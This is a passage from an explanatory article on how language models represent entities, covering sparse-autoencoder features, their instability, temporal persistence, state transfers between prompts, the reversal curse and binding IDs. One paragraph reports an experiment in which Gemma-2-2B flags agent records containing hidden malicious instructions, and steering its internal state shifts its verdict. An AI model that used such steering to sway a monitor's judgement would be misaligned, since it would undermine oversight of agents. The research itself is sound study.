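Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature affects Sonnet's answers by fixing it at ten times its highest natural activation. Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version of Claude with the feature turned up, and its answers kept returning to the bridge. The feature clearly influences what the model writes about. As with other strong steering, though, no ordinary text would put the model in this state, and the result doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to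 recall the bridge's length or who designed it. Steering with the sum of several directions for bridges and San Francisco might produce much the same answers.

Few of the features duplicated entity cells. For a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary, the team searched all earlier layers for the neuron most correlated with each feature. For 82% of these features, that correlation was 0.3 or less.

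*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post from the same period, objects that the feature's name gives a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. This is compatible with the ratings, since weak activations are far more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour, and that rounding the weak ones down to zero can improve specificity with little loss of reconstruction quality. This is a reasonable defence of the label for strong activations, but a researcher who treats every non-zero activation as a mention of the bridge will mostly be wrong.

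### Which entities get a feature

Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the larger a dictionary generally must be to include a feature for it. This follows from the training objective, because a feature lowers the average loss only on tokens where it is active. A feature for a bridge that appears once in a hundred million tokens would barely lower it, so training assigns the SAE's limited features to more common patterns first.

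Larger dictionaries help less than their size suggests. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in this dictionary. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, particularly for less famous entities. The model may represent the other boroughs with combinations of more general features, or in the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

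Work on newer models has found more features for entities, though it does not suggest that each entity has exactly one. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for Michael Jordan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the known-entity features in Gemma 2 are not specific to any one entity.

### How much of a feature comes from the tool

If an SAE finds units that the model already uses, the result should not depend much on arbitrary training choices, such as the size of the dictionary. But a small dictionary might have one feature for American presidents, where a larger one has a feature for Obama and a still larger one has separate features for Obama as a candidate and as an author. Researchers call this *feature splitting*, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) already described it in a one-layer transformer. Whether an SAE has a single feature for Obama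 therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues found that some features in their larger dictionaries carried information the smaller ones had missed, while others were more specific versions of features the smaller ones already had. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but the larger ones did not simply add to them, so no size was the correct one. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. We would expect this if the original feature had merged several descriptions, as in the calculation for the bridge. This result doesn't prove that the model has no separate concept of Einstein, because a direction for an individual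 could also lie close to directions for his properties.

*Absorption* is a different problem, in which a general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues. A feature for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for "lion" already includes that information, and using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Similarly, a feature for bridges could be inactive on the Golden Gate Bridge, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent it as a bridge.

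The random seed should matter even less than the size of the dictionary, since it only sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, with different seeds. They then matched the features of two dictionaries one-to-one so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

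Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on an MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single training run can therefore miss patterns that another run would find.

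These experiments didn't separate features for people and places from the rest. Those features may be especially unstable, because most individuals appear rarely in ordinary text, and the features that were active least often tended to be the ones that no other run found. Among the other features, stability was less regularly related to frequency.

### How SAE researchers have replied

One reply is that the instability depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported similar results from training runs with two different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose accept that earlier researchers found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, but note that those researchers used smaller dictionaries and the older type of SAE, which has the penalty described above. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, that type was also more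 stable than newer SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations. Longer training also increased the overlap, but adding features to the dictionary reduced it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that scaling up SAEs will eventually give every entity its own feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more substantial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in an independently trained SAE, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to rebuild the model's states and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to rare patterns of spelling or wording.

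Gerasimov and colleagues also found that many unstable features come from a stable structure that different SAEs divide up differently. Suppose a model uses a plane, a two-dimensional set of directions, to represent a group of related meanings. One SAE might describe the plane with a horizontal and a vertical feature, and another with two diagonal ones. None of the features would match, even though both sets cover the same plane. They reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true structure they knew.

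This reply defends the claim that SAEs detect something real in the model, but it weakens the case for entity features. If several related individuals share a plane, the model may distinguish them by their positions in it, and the dictionary may not contain a direction for any one of them. The reply also makes a stronger case for a feature representing Obama than for one representing a local councillor, because the councillor's name is itself a rare pattern of spelling.

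Paulo and Belrose more pragmatically treat an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide up the model's states, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. On that view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature still shows that some direction in Sonnet tracks the bridge across languages and affects the output. Its appearance as a single dictionary entry shows much less about the model. Before treating an entity feature as more than a convenient summary, one would want it to reappear in SAEs trained with several seeds and dictionary sizes. It should also stay selective when the alternatives share most of the entity's properties, such as another suspension bridge in San Francisco Bay.

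### Treating each token separately

These objections all concern the state at a single token, but concepts of entities also have to persist across tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard objective makes a poor assumption about how concepts behave over a text. Its example is a sentence describing attributes of Harry Potter. Successive words describe the same boy, so much of the information in the model's states is shared from one token to the next.

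Their argument starts from a standard result in statistics. Minimising an error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable explanation of the data, where the error measures how well an explanation fits and the penalty expresses how probable it was beforehand. If z(t) is the list of feature activations at token t and R is the penalty on it, the SAE's prior assumption for a text of T tokens is

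P(z(1), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λR(z(1))) × … × exp(−λR(z(T)))

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the probability is a product over tokens, and the features active at one token give no information about those active at the next. Ten activations of a Harry Potter feature in a single sentence are exactly as probable as ten scattered through an encyclopaedia. The assumption also implies that every position in a text needs about the same number of features, whether it is the fifth word or the five-hundredth.

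Lubana and colleagues then checked both implications in two language models. The number of independent ways the states vary grew steadily with position, so later tokens seem to need more concepts. To measure how much tokens depend on earlier ones, they approximated the state at one token as closely as possible with a combination of earlier states. With 500 tokens of context, the earlier states accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

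That figure measures how much of a state can be expressed as a combination of earlier ones. This is a weaker requirement than predicting the state, because the method fits the best combination to a state that is already known. A large set of earlier states can also match part of almost any vector. In a model with 2,304 numbers per state, 500 random directions would capture about a fifth of a vector that varied equally in all directions. The researchers plotted a baseline to allow for such effects, and the dependence they found is much stronger than chance. But the shared information may be about topic, style or grammar as well as about Harry.

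The assumption doesn't prevent an SAE from detecting Harry at several tokens in a row. Attention has brought earlier information into each state, and the SAE will activate his feature wherever the state contains enough information about him. But Lubana and colleagues prove that when the limit on active features is too low to represent everything the context has added, an SAE with low error must activate different sets of features for some almost identical states. Harry's feature might turn off between two words, or another feature for him might replace it, even though the model's state hardly changed.

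### A predictable part and a new part

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each state in two (apart from a small error):

h(t) = p(t) + n(t)

An attention module computes the predictable part p(t) by comparing the current state with earlier ones and building a weighted mixture of their features. An ordinary SAE then describes the remainder, the new part n(t), and only this part has to be sparse. In a sentence about Harry Potter, his first mention should contribute mainly to the new part. At later words, the information that he is a wizard and the subject of the sentence could move to the predictable part, leaving the new part to represent what the latest word adds.

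In Gemma-2-2B, the method rebuilt the model's states about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. On 50 short stories that the researchers generated with clear boundaries between events, the predictable parts of the states at two tokens were much more similar if both tokens belonged to the same event. The new parts and the features of ordinary SAEs showed little of this structure. In another story, SAE features grouped tokens largely by word, so occurrences of "and" ended up together wherever they appeared in the plot.

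The predictable part made up about 80% of the length of the rebuilt states on web text, but alone explained only 17% of their variance, compared with 66% for the new part. The researchers suggest that the predictable part captures a slowly changing average, while the new part captures most of the changes from token to token. Either part could contain what distinguishes one entity from another. The researchers didn't test whether the predictable part records which person a passage is about, and because it isn't sparse, nobody can simply look up a Harry Potter feature in it.

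### How long a feature lasts after a mention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence for individual features. They began with ordinary SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and asked how strongly a feature's direction was still present in the model's state τ tokens after the feature became active:

R(τ) = (average strength τ tokens later − usual strength) / (average strength when active − usual strength)

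A value of 1 means nothing has faded, and 0 means the direction is back to its usual level. In natural documents, the typical value was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. It fell to about zero much sooner in text made by joining sentences from unrelated documents. The decline in natural documents roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 0.32. On that curve, about 40% of the strength at the next token would remain after 16 tokens, and about 14% after 512.

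This measure includes later tokens that activate the same feature again. If an article about the Golden Gate Bridge names the bridge in every paragraph, the bridge feature will score highly even if the model drops the information between mentions. The comparison with shuffled sentences shows that persistence depends on a continuous document, but it doesn't show whether the model retains information from one mention or repeated mentions reactivate the feature.

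The team then built an SAE that gives each feature its own memory. If a(t) is a feature's new activation at token t, its persistent value s(t) is

s(t) = λs(t−1) + (1−λ)a(t)

Here λ is a persistence coefficient between 0 and 0.999, unrelated to the penalty of the same name. The SAE rebuilds the model's state from s(t). Training raises λ for a feature if carrying its value forward helps to rebuild later states. If nothing activates the feature again, its value is multiplied by λ at each token.

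| Persistence coefficient | Left after 1 token | After 5 tokens | After 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (about the median in Pythia-160M) | 13% | under 0.01% | almost nothing |
| 0.44 (higher than about 95% of features in Pythia-160M) | 44% | 1.6% | almost nothing |
| 0.918 (a cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B) | 92% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 0.999 (the upper limit) | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Most features are therefore fast, with a memory of only a token or two. Luo and colleagues found that faster features were disproportionately active at nouns, and slower ones at punctuation and conjunctions. Fast features were also easier to explain from the texts that activated them, and typically matched a particular word or phrase. Slow features responded to broad subjects such as cosmology, high-performance cars or ethnic conflict.

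In text that joined exam questions from different subjects, the slowest 1% of features in Gemma-2-2B identified the current subject with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. A random 1% scored 0.56. The slow features identified the subject by accumulating activation over many tokens. In one example, their momentary activations were hardly more similar within a subject than between subjects, but their accumulated values differed sharply between subjects.

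Slow information can also affect a model's judgement. Gemma-2-2B was given records of an AI agent's work, some containing a hidden malicious instruction, and was asked whether to flag each one. Pushing the model's state along a direction built from the slow features changed its preference for "yes" or "no" more than directions built from other features did. The slow features also still helped to identify the records with an instruction up to 350 tokens after it. The formula's memory can explain little of this persistence for a feature like the cosmology one, whose carried value is nearly gone after 50 tokens. Later text must keep activating such features, probably because the language model's own states still contain information about the instruction.

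These results suggest that the model's state at the tokens after a name soon stops representing the individual in detail but still represents the topic. It might represent "American politics" for hundreds of tokens but "Obama" for only a few, until the text mentions him again. But this is an inference from broad categories of words, because Luo and colleagues didn't report names separately from other nouns or follow individual people through a text. Larger models may also retain more. The median coefficient rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, though even in the larger model only about a third of a feature's value remains after one token.

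There is some evidence that ordinary SAEs lose little by ignoring earlier tokens. Luo and colleagues added each feature's activation on the previous token to an ordinary SAE's reconstruction, which removed less than 1% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. This correction could only carry each feature forward along its own direction, so it might miss information that is encoded differently from one token to the next. Still, most of the error does not seem to be information simply carried over from the previous token.

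A model can still use information about an entity even if its feature for that entity is fast. The keys and values computed at a name stay in the cache as long as the name is in the context, and later attention heads can read them directly. Suppose a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge once and contains a question about "its" colour 300 tokens later. The information about the bridge can stay at the position of the name, so the tokens in between don't have to carry it. If they don't, an SAE applied to those tokens would not find it.

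## Does what a model knows about an entity serve every question about it?

When the name "Golden Gate Bridge" comes before a question about the bridge's colour, the model's state at the name is exactly the same as it would be if the question were about the bridge's length or designer. The same state has to serve every question that follows, so a transformer automatically passes part of the generality test whenever the name comes first.

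That is a weak form of generality, though. In many questions, such as "What colour is the Golden Gate Bridge?", part of the question comes before the name, so the model can compute a different state at the name for each question. A state can also be useful for many questions without containing the answers, since attention heads may supply some of the facts, as Geva and colleagues found.

Researchers have looked for stronger evidence in two ways. Some copied a model's internal state for an entity from one question into another and checked how the answer changed. Others taught a model a fact with an entity in one role, such as the person a sentence describes, then asked for the fact with the entity in another role.

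### Moving an entity's state into another question

*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) compares recalling a fact to running a function. In "The capital of France is", the function is "capital of", its input is France and its output is Paris. If this description is right, the model's state for France should also work as an input to other functions.

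They tested this in Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b by replacing the early-layer states at one subject's name with the state for another subject, taken from a prompt about a different relation. For example, they might put the state for France from a prompt about its currency into a prompt about the capital of Japan. Across six relations and two phrasings, the model gave the answer it would have given if the prompt had named the substituted subject in 92% to 97% of cases.

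In "Given France, its capital is", the name comes before the relation, so the model's state at the name can't depend on the question. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first and could have shaped that state. Accuracy was almost as high with the second phrasing, which suggests that whatever the relation adds to the state does little to stop it from being used to answer other questions.

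This was a fairly easy test because the models could already give every fact in both phrasings, and only the first token of an answer counted. The swapped layers also started at the bottom of the network, where a state holds little more than the name. But swapping one layer at a time still had a clear effect up to the middle layers, so the result doesn't depend only on names.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's internal state at an entity's name represents the entity's attributes separately. Their benchmark, *RAVEL*, evaluates methods that try to isolate one attribute, such as the country a city is in, and change it without disturbing the others. In Llama2-7B, they found that some attributes are more entangled than others and that separate representations of them emerge over the layers. The state at a name can therefore have partly distinct components for different questions.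 Either a general-purpose concept or a bundle of separate associations stored at the same position could be organised this way.

The model can also use an entity that the prompt describes without naming. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". In their graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for capitals largely unchanged.

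The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by putting Oakland in the prompt instead of Dallas. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The features for the intermediate state clearly affect the answer, and the model can activate them from a description of that state. But both prompts ask for a capital, so the swap doesn't show that the model would use the same features to answer a question about California's governor or area.

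### How much of an entity's effect carries over

In *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an entity's effect a swap reproduced, which a right answer after the swap doesn't show. They compared each transfer with the effect of actually changing the name. One of their questions is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?" SLIB and JDeveloper are both software, and the dataset lists Oracle Corporation as JDeveloper's developer and Java as its programming language. Replacing "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" changes the probability of "Oracle Corporation" relative to that of "Java".

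The researchers tried to produce the same change while the question still named SLIB. They took two questions about the other attribute, such as "What programming language was used to write SLIB?", and recorded the model's states halfway through its layers, once with each name. For each question, they computed

difference = state(JDeveloper) − state(SLIB)

They averaged the differences from the two questions, giving more weight to the question whose original state was closer to the target's. They added this average to the developer question's states at the name and the words after it, and ran the remaining layers.

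Let c be the log probability of "Oracle Corporation" minus that of "Java". The actual effect of the new name is

δc = c(JDeveloper) − c(SLIB)

and the error of a transfer is the gap between δc and the change the transfer produced. The researchers compared this error with that of predicting no change:

share removed = 1 − (average error of the transfer / average error of predicting no change)

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the actual effect averaged 2.87 nats (one nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7). The average error after a transfer was 1.57 nats, so the transfer removed 45% of the error.

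On the same 140 questions, transfers removed 49% of the error in Llama-3.2-1B but only 22% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma's low score seems to come mostly from the input format, which left out the special token that normally opens Gemma's input. That first token absorbs attention in these models, and Gemma 2 works worse without it. With the token restored, transfers removed 58% to 69% of the error in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, across three sets of questions. Results from the two formats aren't directly comparable, because the token also made the actual effects larger. Without the token, transfers removed 51% of the error in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 46% in a Llama model with 8 billion, about as much as in the small models.

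In all three small models, differences recorded for another pair of names, such as Apache Derby and OpenLayers, gave larger errors than predicting no change, so the effect depended on using the right entity. Copying the change in the language question's output scores, instead of its internal states, removed 33% of the error in the small Llama model but almost none in the small Qwen and Gemma models. The later layers that process the receiving question must therefore contribute to the result.

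### The part that depends on the question

A transfer can score well on this measure without helping the model answer the particular question. JDeveloper is an Oracle product, so its name may make "Oracle Corporation" more probable in any sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore split the effect into a shift that both questions share and a shift towards each question's own answer. The table illustrates the split with invented numbers.

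| Shift towards "Oracle Corporation" and away from "Java", in nats | Developer question | Language question |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shift after changing the name | 5 | 1 |
| Shared part | 3 | 3 |
| Part specific to the question | +2 | −2 |

The shared part is the average of the two actual shifts, and the specific part is half the difference between them. If a transfer shifts both questions by 3, the average error falls by a third, from 3 to 2, but the error in the specific part stays the same.

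The small models behaved similarly in the plain format. Transfers cut the error in the shared part by 34% to 62% but did not reliably reduce the error in the specific part. The specific error rose by 11% in Llama-3.2-1B, which had the best overall score of the three.

Larger models did better, though not consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, transfers lowered the specific error by 34% to 36% on new entities, while differences from another pair of names lowered it by 5% at most. Both models passed a planned test on the first set of new entities, but neither result remains significant after correcting for all 223 tests in the study. Only Llama passed on the second set, and its result remains significant after the same correction. On the original questions, the specific error also fell in Gemma with its opening token restored and in five of the six models in chat format. The failure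 in the small models is therefore partly due to format.

The most informative experiment recorded differences in requests that ask for no particular attribute, such as "Tell me about JDeveloper." The researchers then inserted the same difference at the name in both the developer question and the language question. Because both questions received the same difference, any shift of each towards its own answer had to come from how the rest of its computation used that difference. The specific error fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. It also fell more than when the researchers inserted random differences or differences from other names. All six models passed the planned tests, although Llama-3.2-1B did not pass under the stricter correction.

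A general-purpose concept would produce this pattern. The model forms a state for the entity before it receives a specific question, then uses that state differently for different questions. The state can't be only a general tendency to mention Oracle, because that would shift the answers to both questions in the same direction.

The transfers reproduced only part of the effect, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents JDeveloper differently in each question. When the researchers inserted the developer question's own difference at the name alone, it reproduced only somewhat more of the effect than a difference from another question. By the middle layers, some of the information has evidently moved to later positions, so no state at the name could produce the whole effect.

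A single direction in the model's activations also didn't account for the whole effect. In five of the six models, differences aligned token by token worked better than the best of 90 ways of adding a single vector. Searching for one direction per entity, such as a single autoencoder feature, could therefore miss part of what the model uses.

However, the measure has a serious limitation: it compares listed answers that the small models almost never produce. In the plain format, these answers typically had a combined probability of less than one in ten thousand. When the researchers let the models write freely after a transfer, the text matched the answer to the question with the changed name in only 5% to 23% of cases. Unlike Wang and Xu, the researchers also didn't select facts the models knew. Some of the question-specific effect may therefore be missing simply because the models lacked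 the knowledge, especially about software as obscure as SLIB.

### Facts learned in one direction

Most facts concern more than one entity. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models can often recall such a fact when asked about one entity but not when asked about the other. For example, a model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

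Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as one introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first in the sentences for one set of 30 facts, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then tested the model by giving it names and asking for the descriptions, and by giving it descriptions and asking for the names.

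| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was trained on facts with the name first and then given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models, more data and extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help.

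The researchers found a similar asymmetry in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son was. Its training to protect people's privacy may have lowered the second figure, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent. If a prompt contained the fact, the models could easily reverse it.

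The reversal curse does not by itself count against stable concepts, because a model can have a stable concept of each of two people and still get from one to the other in only one direction. Suppose a model has one stable state for Cruise and another for Pfeiffer. Training on a sentence that names Cruise first changes the weights so that his state leads to her name. Her name is only an output at that point, and nothing in the update makes her state lead to his.

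Experiments that change how models are trained support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping chosen parts, such as names, intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same computing power. The failure therefore depends heavily on the order in which a model learns to predict words.

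### One entity in two roles

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose a deeper cause of the reversal curse. They argue that a transformer may fail to connect an entity it reads about with the same entity when that entity is the answer. This is a problem of binding within stored knowledge rather than within one text.

They first showed that small transformers can learn reversal under favourable conditions. They gave each entity its own learned vector instead of a name made of tokens, and invented facts using six pairs of inverse relations. The training data included both directions of each fact for some entities. For the rest, it included only one direction, and the models had to infer the other. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the missing direction, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

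Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a forename and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers now scored 0.0%, whatever their depth. Wang and Sun suggest two reasons.

One is *inconsistency*. A model forms its representation of Mary Lee Pfeiffer in the lower layers when it reads her name and in the upper layers when it predicts her name, and standard training does little to make the two match. What the model learns about her as an answer may therefore not carry over to its representation of her as a subject.

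The other is *entanglement*, which means that learning about one entity disturbs another. Suppose two names activate the neurons of an MLP layer in patterns α and β. In a simplified calculation, one training step changes the first entity's representation a by

Δa = −η‖α‖²g(a) − η(α·β)g(b)

where η is the size of the step, and g(a) and g(b) are the gradients of the training error for the two entities. The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is a correction meant for the other entity, and it disappears only if the two patterns do not overlap. Similar names tend to produce overlapping patterns, so training on facts about one Mary could shift the model's representation of another.

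One study tested the idea of inconsistency by training a model to predict the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, which forces the two roles to share a representation. The model could then reverse many facts, but its performance fell as layers were added or more entities shared each token. With 20 entities per token, the performance of some deeper models fell almost to zero. A memory layer that gives each name something close to its own entry recovered much of the loss. Adding this layer to a standard transformer without the new type of prediction did not help.

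These experiments show that connecting the two roles can remove the curse in small models trained on invented facts. They don't show that the roles are separate in a large language model, because the researchers did not look for this separation in one. Their designs also relied on conditions that real text does not meet. The researchers had to know where each entity's representation would form, and the memory layer required every entity to have exactly one name. The researchers say the layer would hinder learning where synonyms exist, as with Rangoon and Yangon.

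Wang and Sun still describe the reversal curse as a failure of current models, but they did not repeat the test of celebrities and their parents on the leading systems of 2025. GPT-4's 33% therefore shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current models. A higher score would also be hard to interpret if the model can write out its reasoning first, because it could list likely actors and recall each one's mother, which turns a reverse question into several forward ones.

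### Questions that take two steps

In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", John Lennon is both the answer to the first step and the subject of the second, but the prompt never names him. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such prompts in *Hopping Too Late*, using six Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether a state represented Lennon by inserting it into another prompt that led the model to name and describe whatever the state stood for. At the last token of "Imagine", this method recovered the intermediate entity (here Lennon) in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from the early layers. The final answer typically appeared at the end of the prompt, in later layers. The models therefore often identified Lennon before his wife, within a single pass through the network.

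The researchers also collected cases in which a model answered each step correctly on its own but failed when a prompt combined them. In many of these cases, they could still read the intermediate entity, though generally from later layers than when the model succeeded. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name.

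They tested this by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and rerunning the layers that follow. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures. These figures are upper limits, as with the similar repair that Lepori and colleagues used for ambiguous words.

These repairs are some evidence against a strict division between roles. If upper layers represented entities in a form that lower layers couldn't use, returning a late state to an early layer would rarely help. It often helped, including when the state came from the upper layers at the end of the prompt. But each state also contains other information from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that the entity's representation alone caused the repairs.

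Biran and colleagues tested no models from 2025 or 2026. Haiku's answer about Dallas shows that a commercial model released in October 2024 could complete two steps without writing anything down, but a single chosen example can't show how often this works. A model that writes out the intermediate step avoids the difficulty, because "John Lennon" then appears in the text and the early layers can process his name in the usual way. Biran and colleagues expected writing out the step to work far better than their repair.

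### Edits that do not spread

Editing a fact is another way to test generality. If a model has one concept of the musician Prince, a new fact about him should be available whenever the model uses that concept. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to check this.

Suppose an edit to a model gives Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should name the same brother when asked about Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. It should list Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, and Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should combine the edit with what it knows about Carminowe, for example to give the professions of Prince's siblings. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and its answer about who his mother is should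 stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods to five models. The methods changed the chosen fact effectively but did poorly on most of these further tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Edits to frequently mentioned entities caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results. In 2026, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* addressed the problem with a new optimisation method.

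A failed edit is weak evidence about the model's original knowledge. Meng and colleagues, for example, chose their edits to make a model give a particular answer to a particular kind of prompt, and an edit can do that without changing whatever the model uses to represent the entity more generally. Some of the tests also require inference. Someone with a stable concept of Lionel Messi might learn that he has joined Inter Miami and not immediately work out that he now lives in the United States.

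The alias test is more relevant here because it requires no inference beyond recognising the name. If an edit works for "Prince" but not for "Prince Roger Nelson", it must have changed something tied to one form of his name. This failure could still be the fault of the editing method, which may attach the fact to the model's early response to the name and leave a shared concept in later layers unchanged.

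### Separate representations or missing routes

These failures may occur because a model has several representations of one entity, each tied to a role such as subject or answer. Or the model may have one representation that it can access when answering some questions but not others.

When the entity is the subject of the question, the evidence favours a single representation that serves different questions. Internal states recorded while the model processed one question also worked in others, and a state recorded with no specific question moved the model towards different answers on different questions. Both results would be surprising if the model used separate representations for a person's birthplace, spouse and political party. The evidence is stronger for well-known facts than for obscure ones, and it doesn't show that the state itself contains all the answers.

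It is less clear whether a model uses the same representation when the entity is the answer. Wang and Sun's experiments suggest that separate representations for the two roles could cause the reversal curse, while the repairs by Biran and colleagues suggest that the separation in large models is at most partial. Models can reverse a fact stated in the prompt, but this fits both readings, because both names are in the text and attention can use the connection between them without a stored route.

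Researchers could test this directly by teaching a model an invented fact with Obama as the answer, such as "The patron of [a fictional library] is Barack Obama." They would record the model's internal state just before it produces his name, then insert that state in place of X in "Where was X born?" and "Who is X's wife?" If the model answered correctly, the state it uses to give Obama as an answer would also work when he is the subject of a question. Any failure to name the library when asked about Obama would then come from a missing link from him to the library. A control would have to rule out that the inserted state conveyed only the next word, "Barack", which the model could process like an ordinary name.

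For now, the simpler explanation of the reversal curse is that the model lacks a route from the second entity back to the first. Next-word training rewards learning the route from the first to the second, but not the route back. This explains why the correct name was no more probable than a random one, and why training on reversed text helps, without assuming that the model has two representations of the same person.

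## How does a model keep track of entities it meets only in the text?

A model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and is then asked who loves pie. Its weights contain some information about the name "Ann" and a good deal about pies, but not that this Ann loves pie. Wang and Sun treated the reversal curse as a binding problem within stored knowledge, but here the model has to link Ann to pie as it reads.

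Binding requires more than having all the words in the context, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Similarly, a model that recorded only Pete, Ann, jam and pie couldn't tell who loves what.

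### Tags that link a person to an attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models keep track of these entities with tags called *binding IDs*. In their main task, the model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and must name the city Bob lives in. The model can get Bangkok as the capital of Thailand from its weights, but only the text links Bob to Thailand. On their account, the model gives Alice and France one tag and Bob and Thailand another, then answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

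They suggested that the model simply adds the tag to the rest of the state. For the k-th pair in the text,

state(person) = f(name) + b(k)

state(country) = g(country) + c(k)

where b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of tag k. If this is right, the average difference between the states of second and first countries, taken over many texts, should leave only c(2) − c(1), because the countries themselves average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They then added it to the state for France and subtracted it from the state for Thailand, which should exchange the tags and leave the countries alone.

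Before the exchange, LLaMA-30B linked people to the right countries at least 99% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 3% or less, because it placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the people's tags instead had the same effect. Exchanging both sets restored accuracy to at least 97%, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

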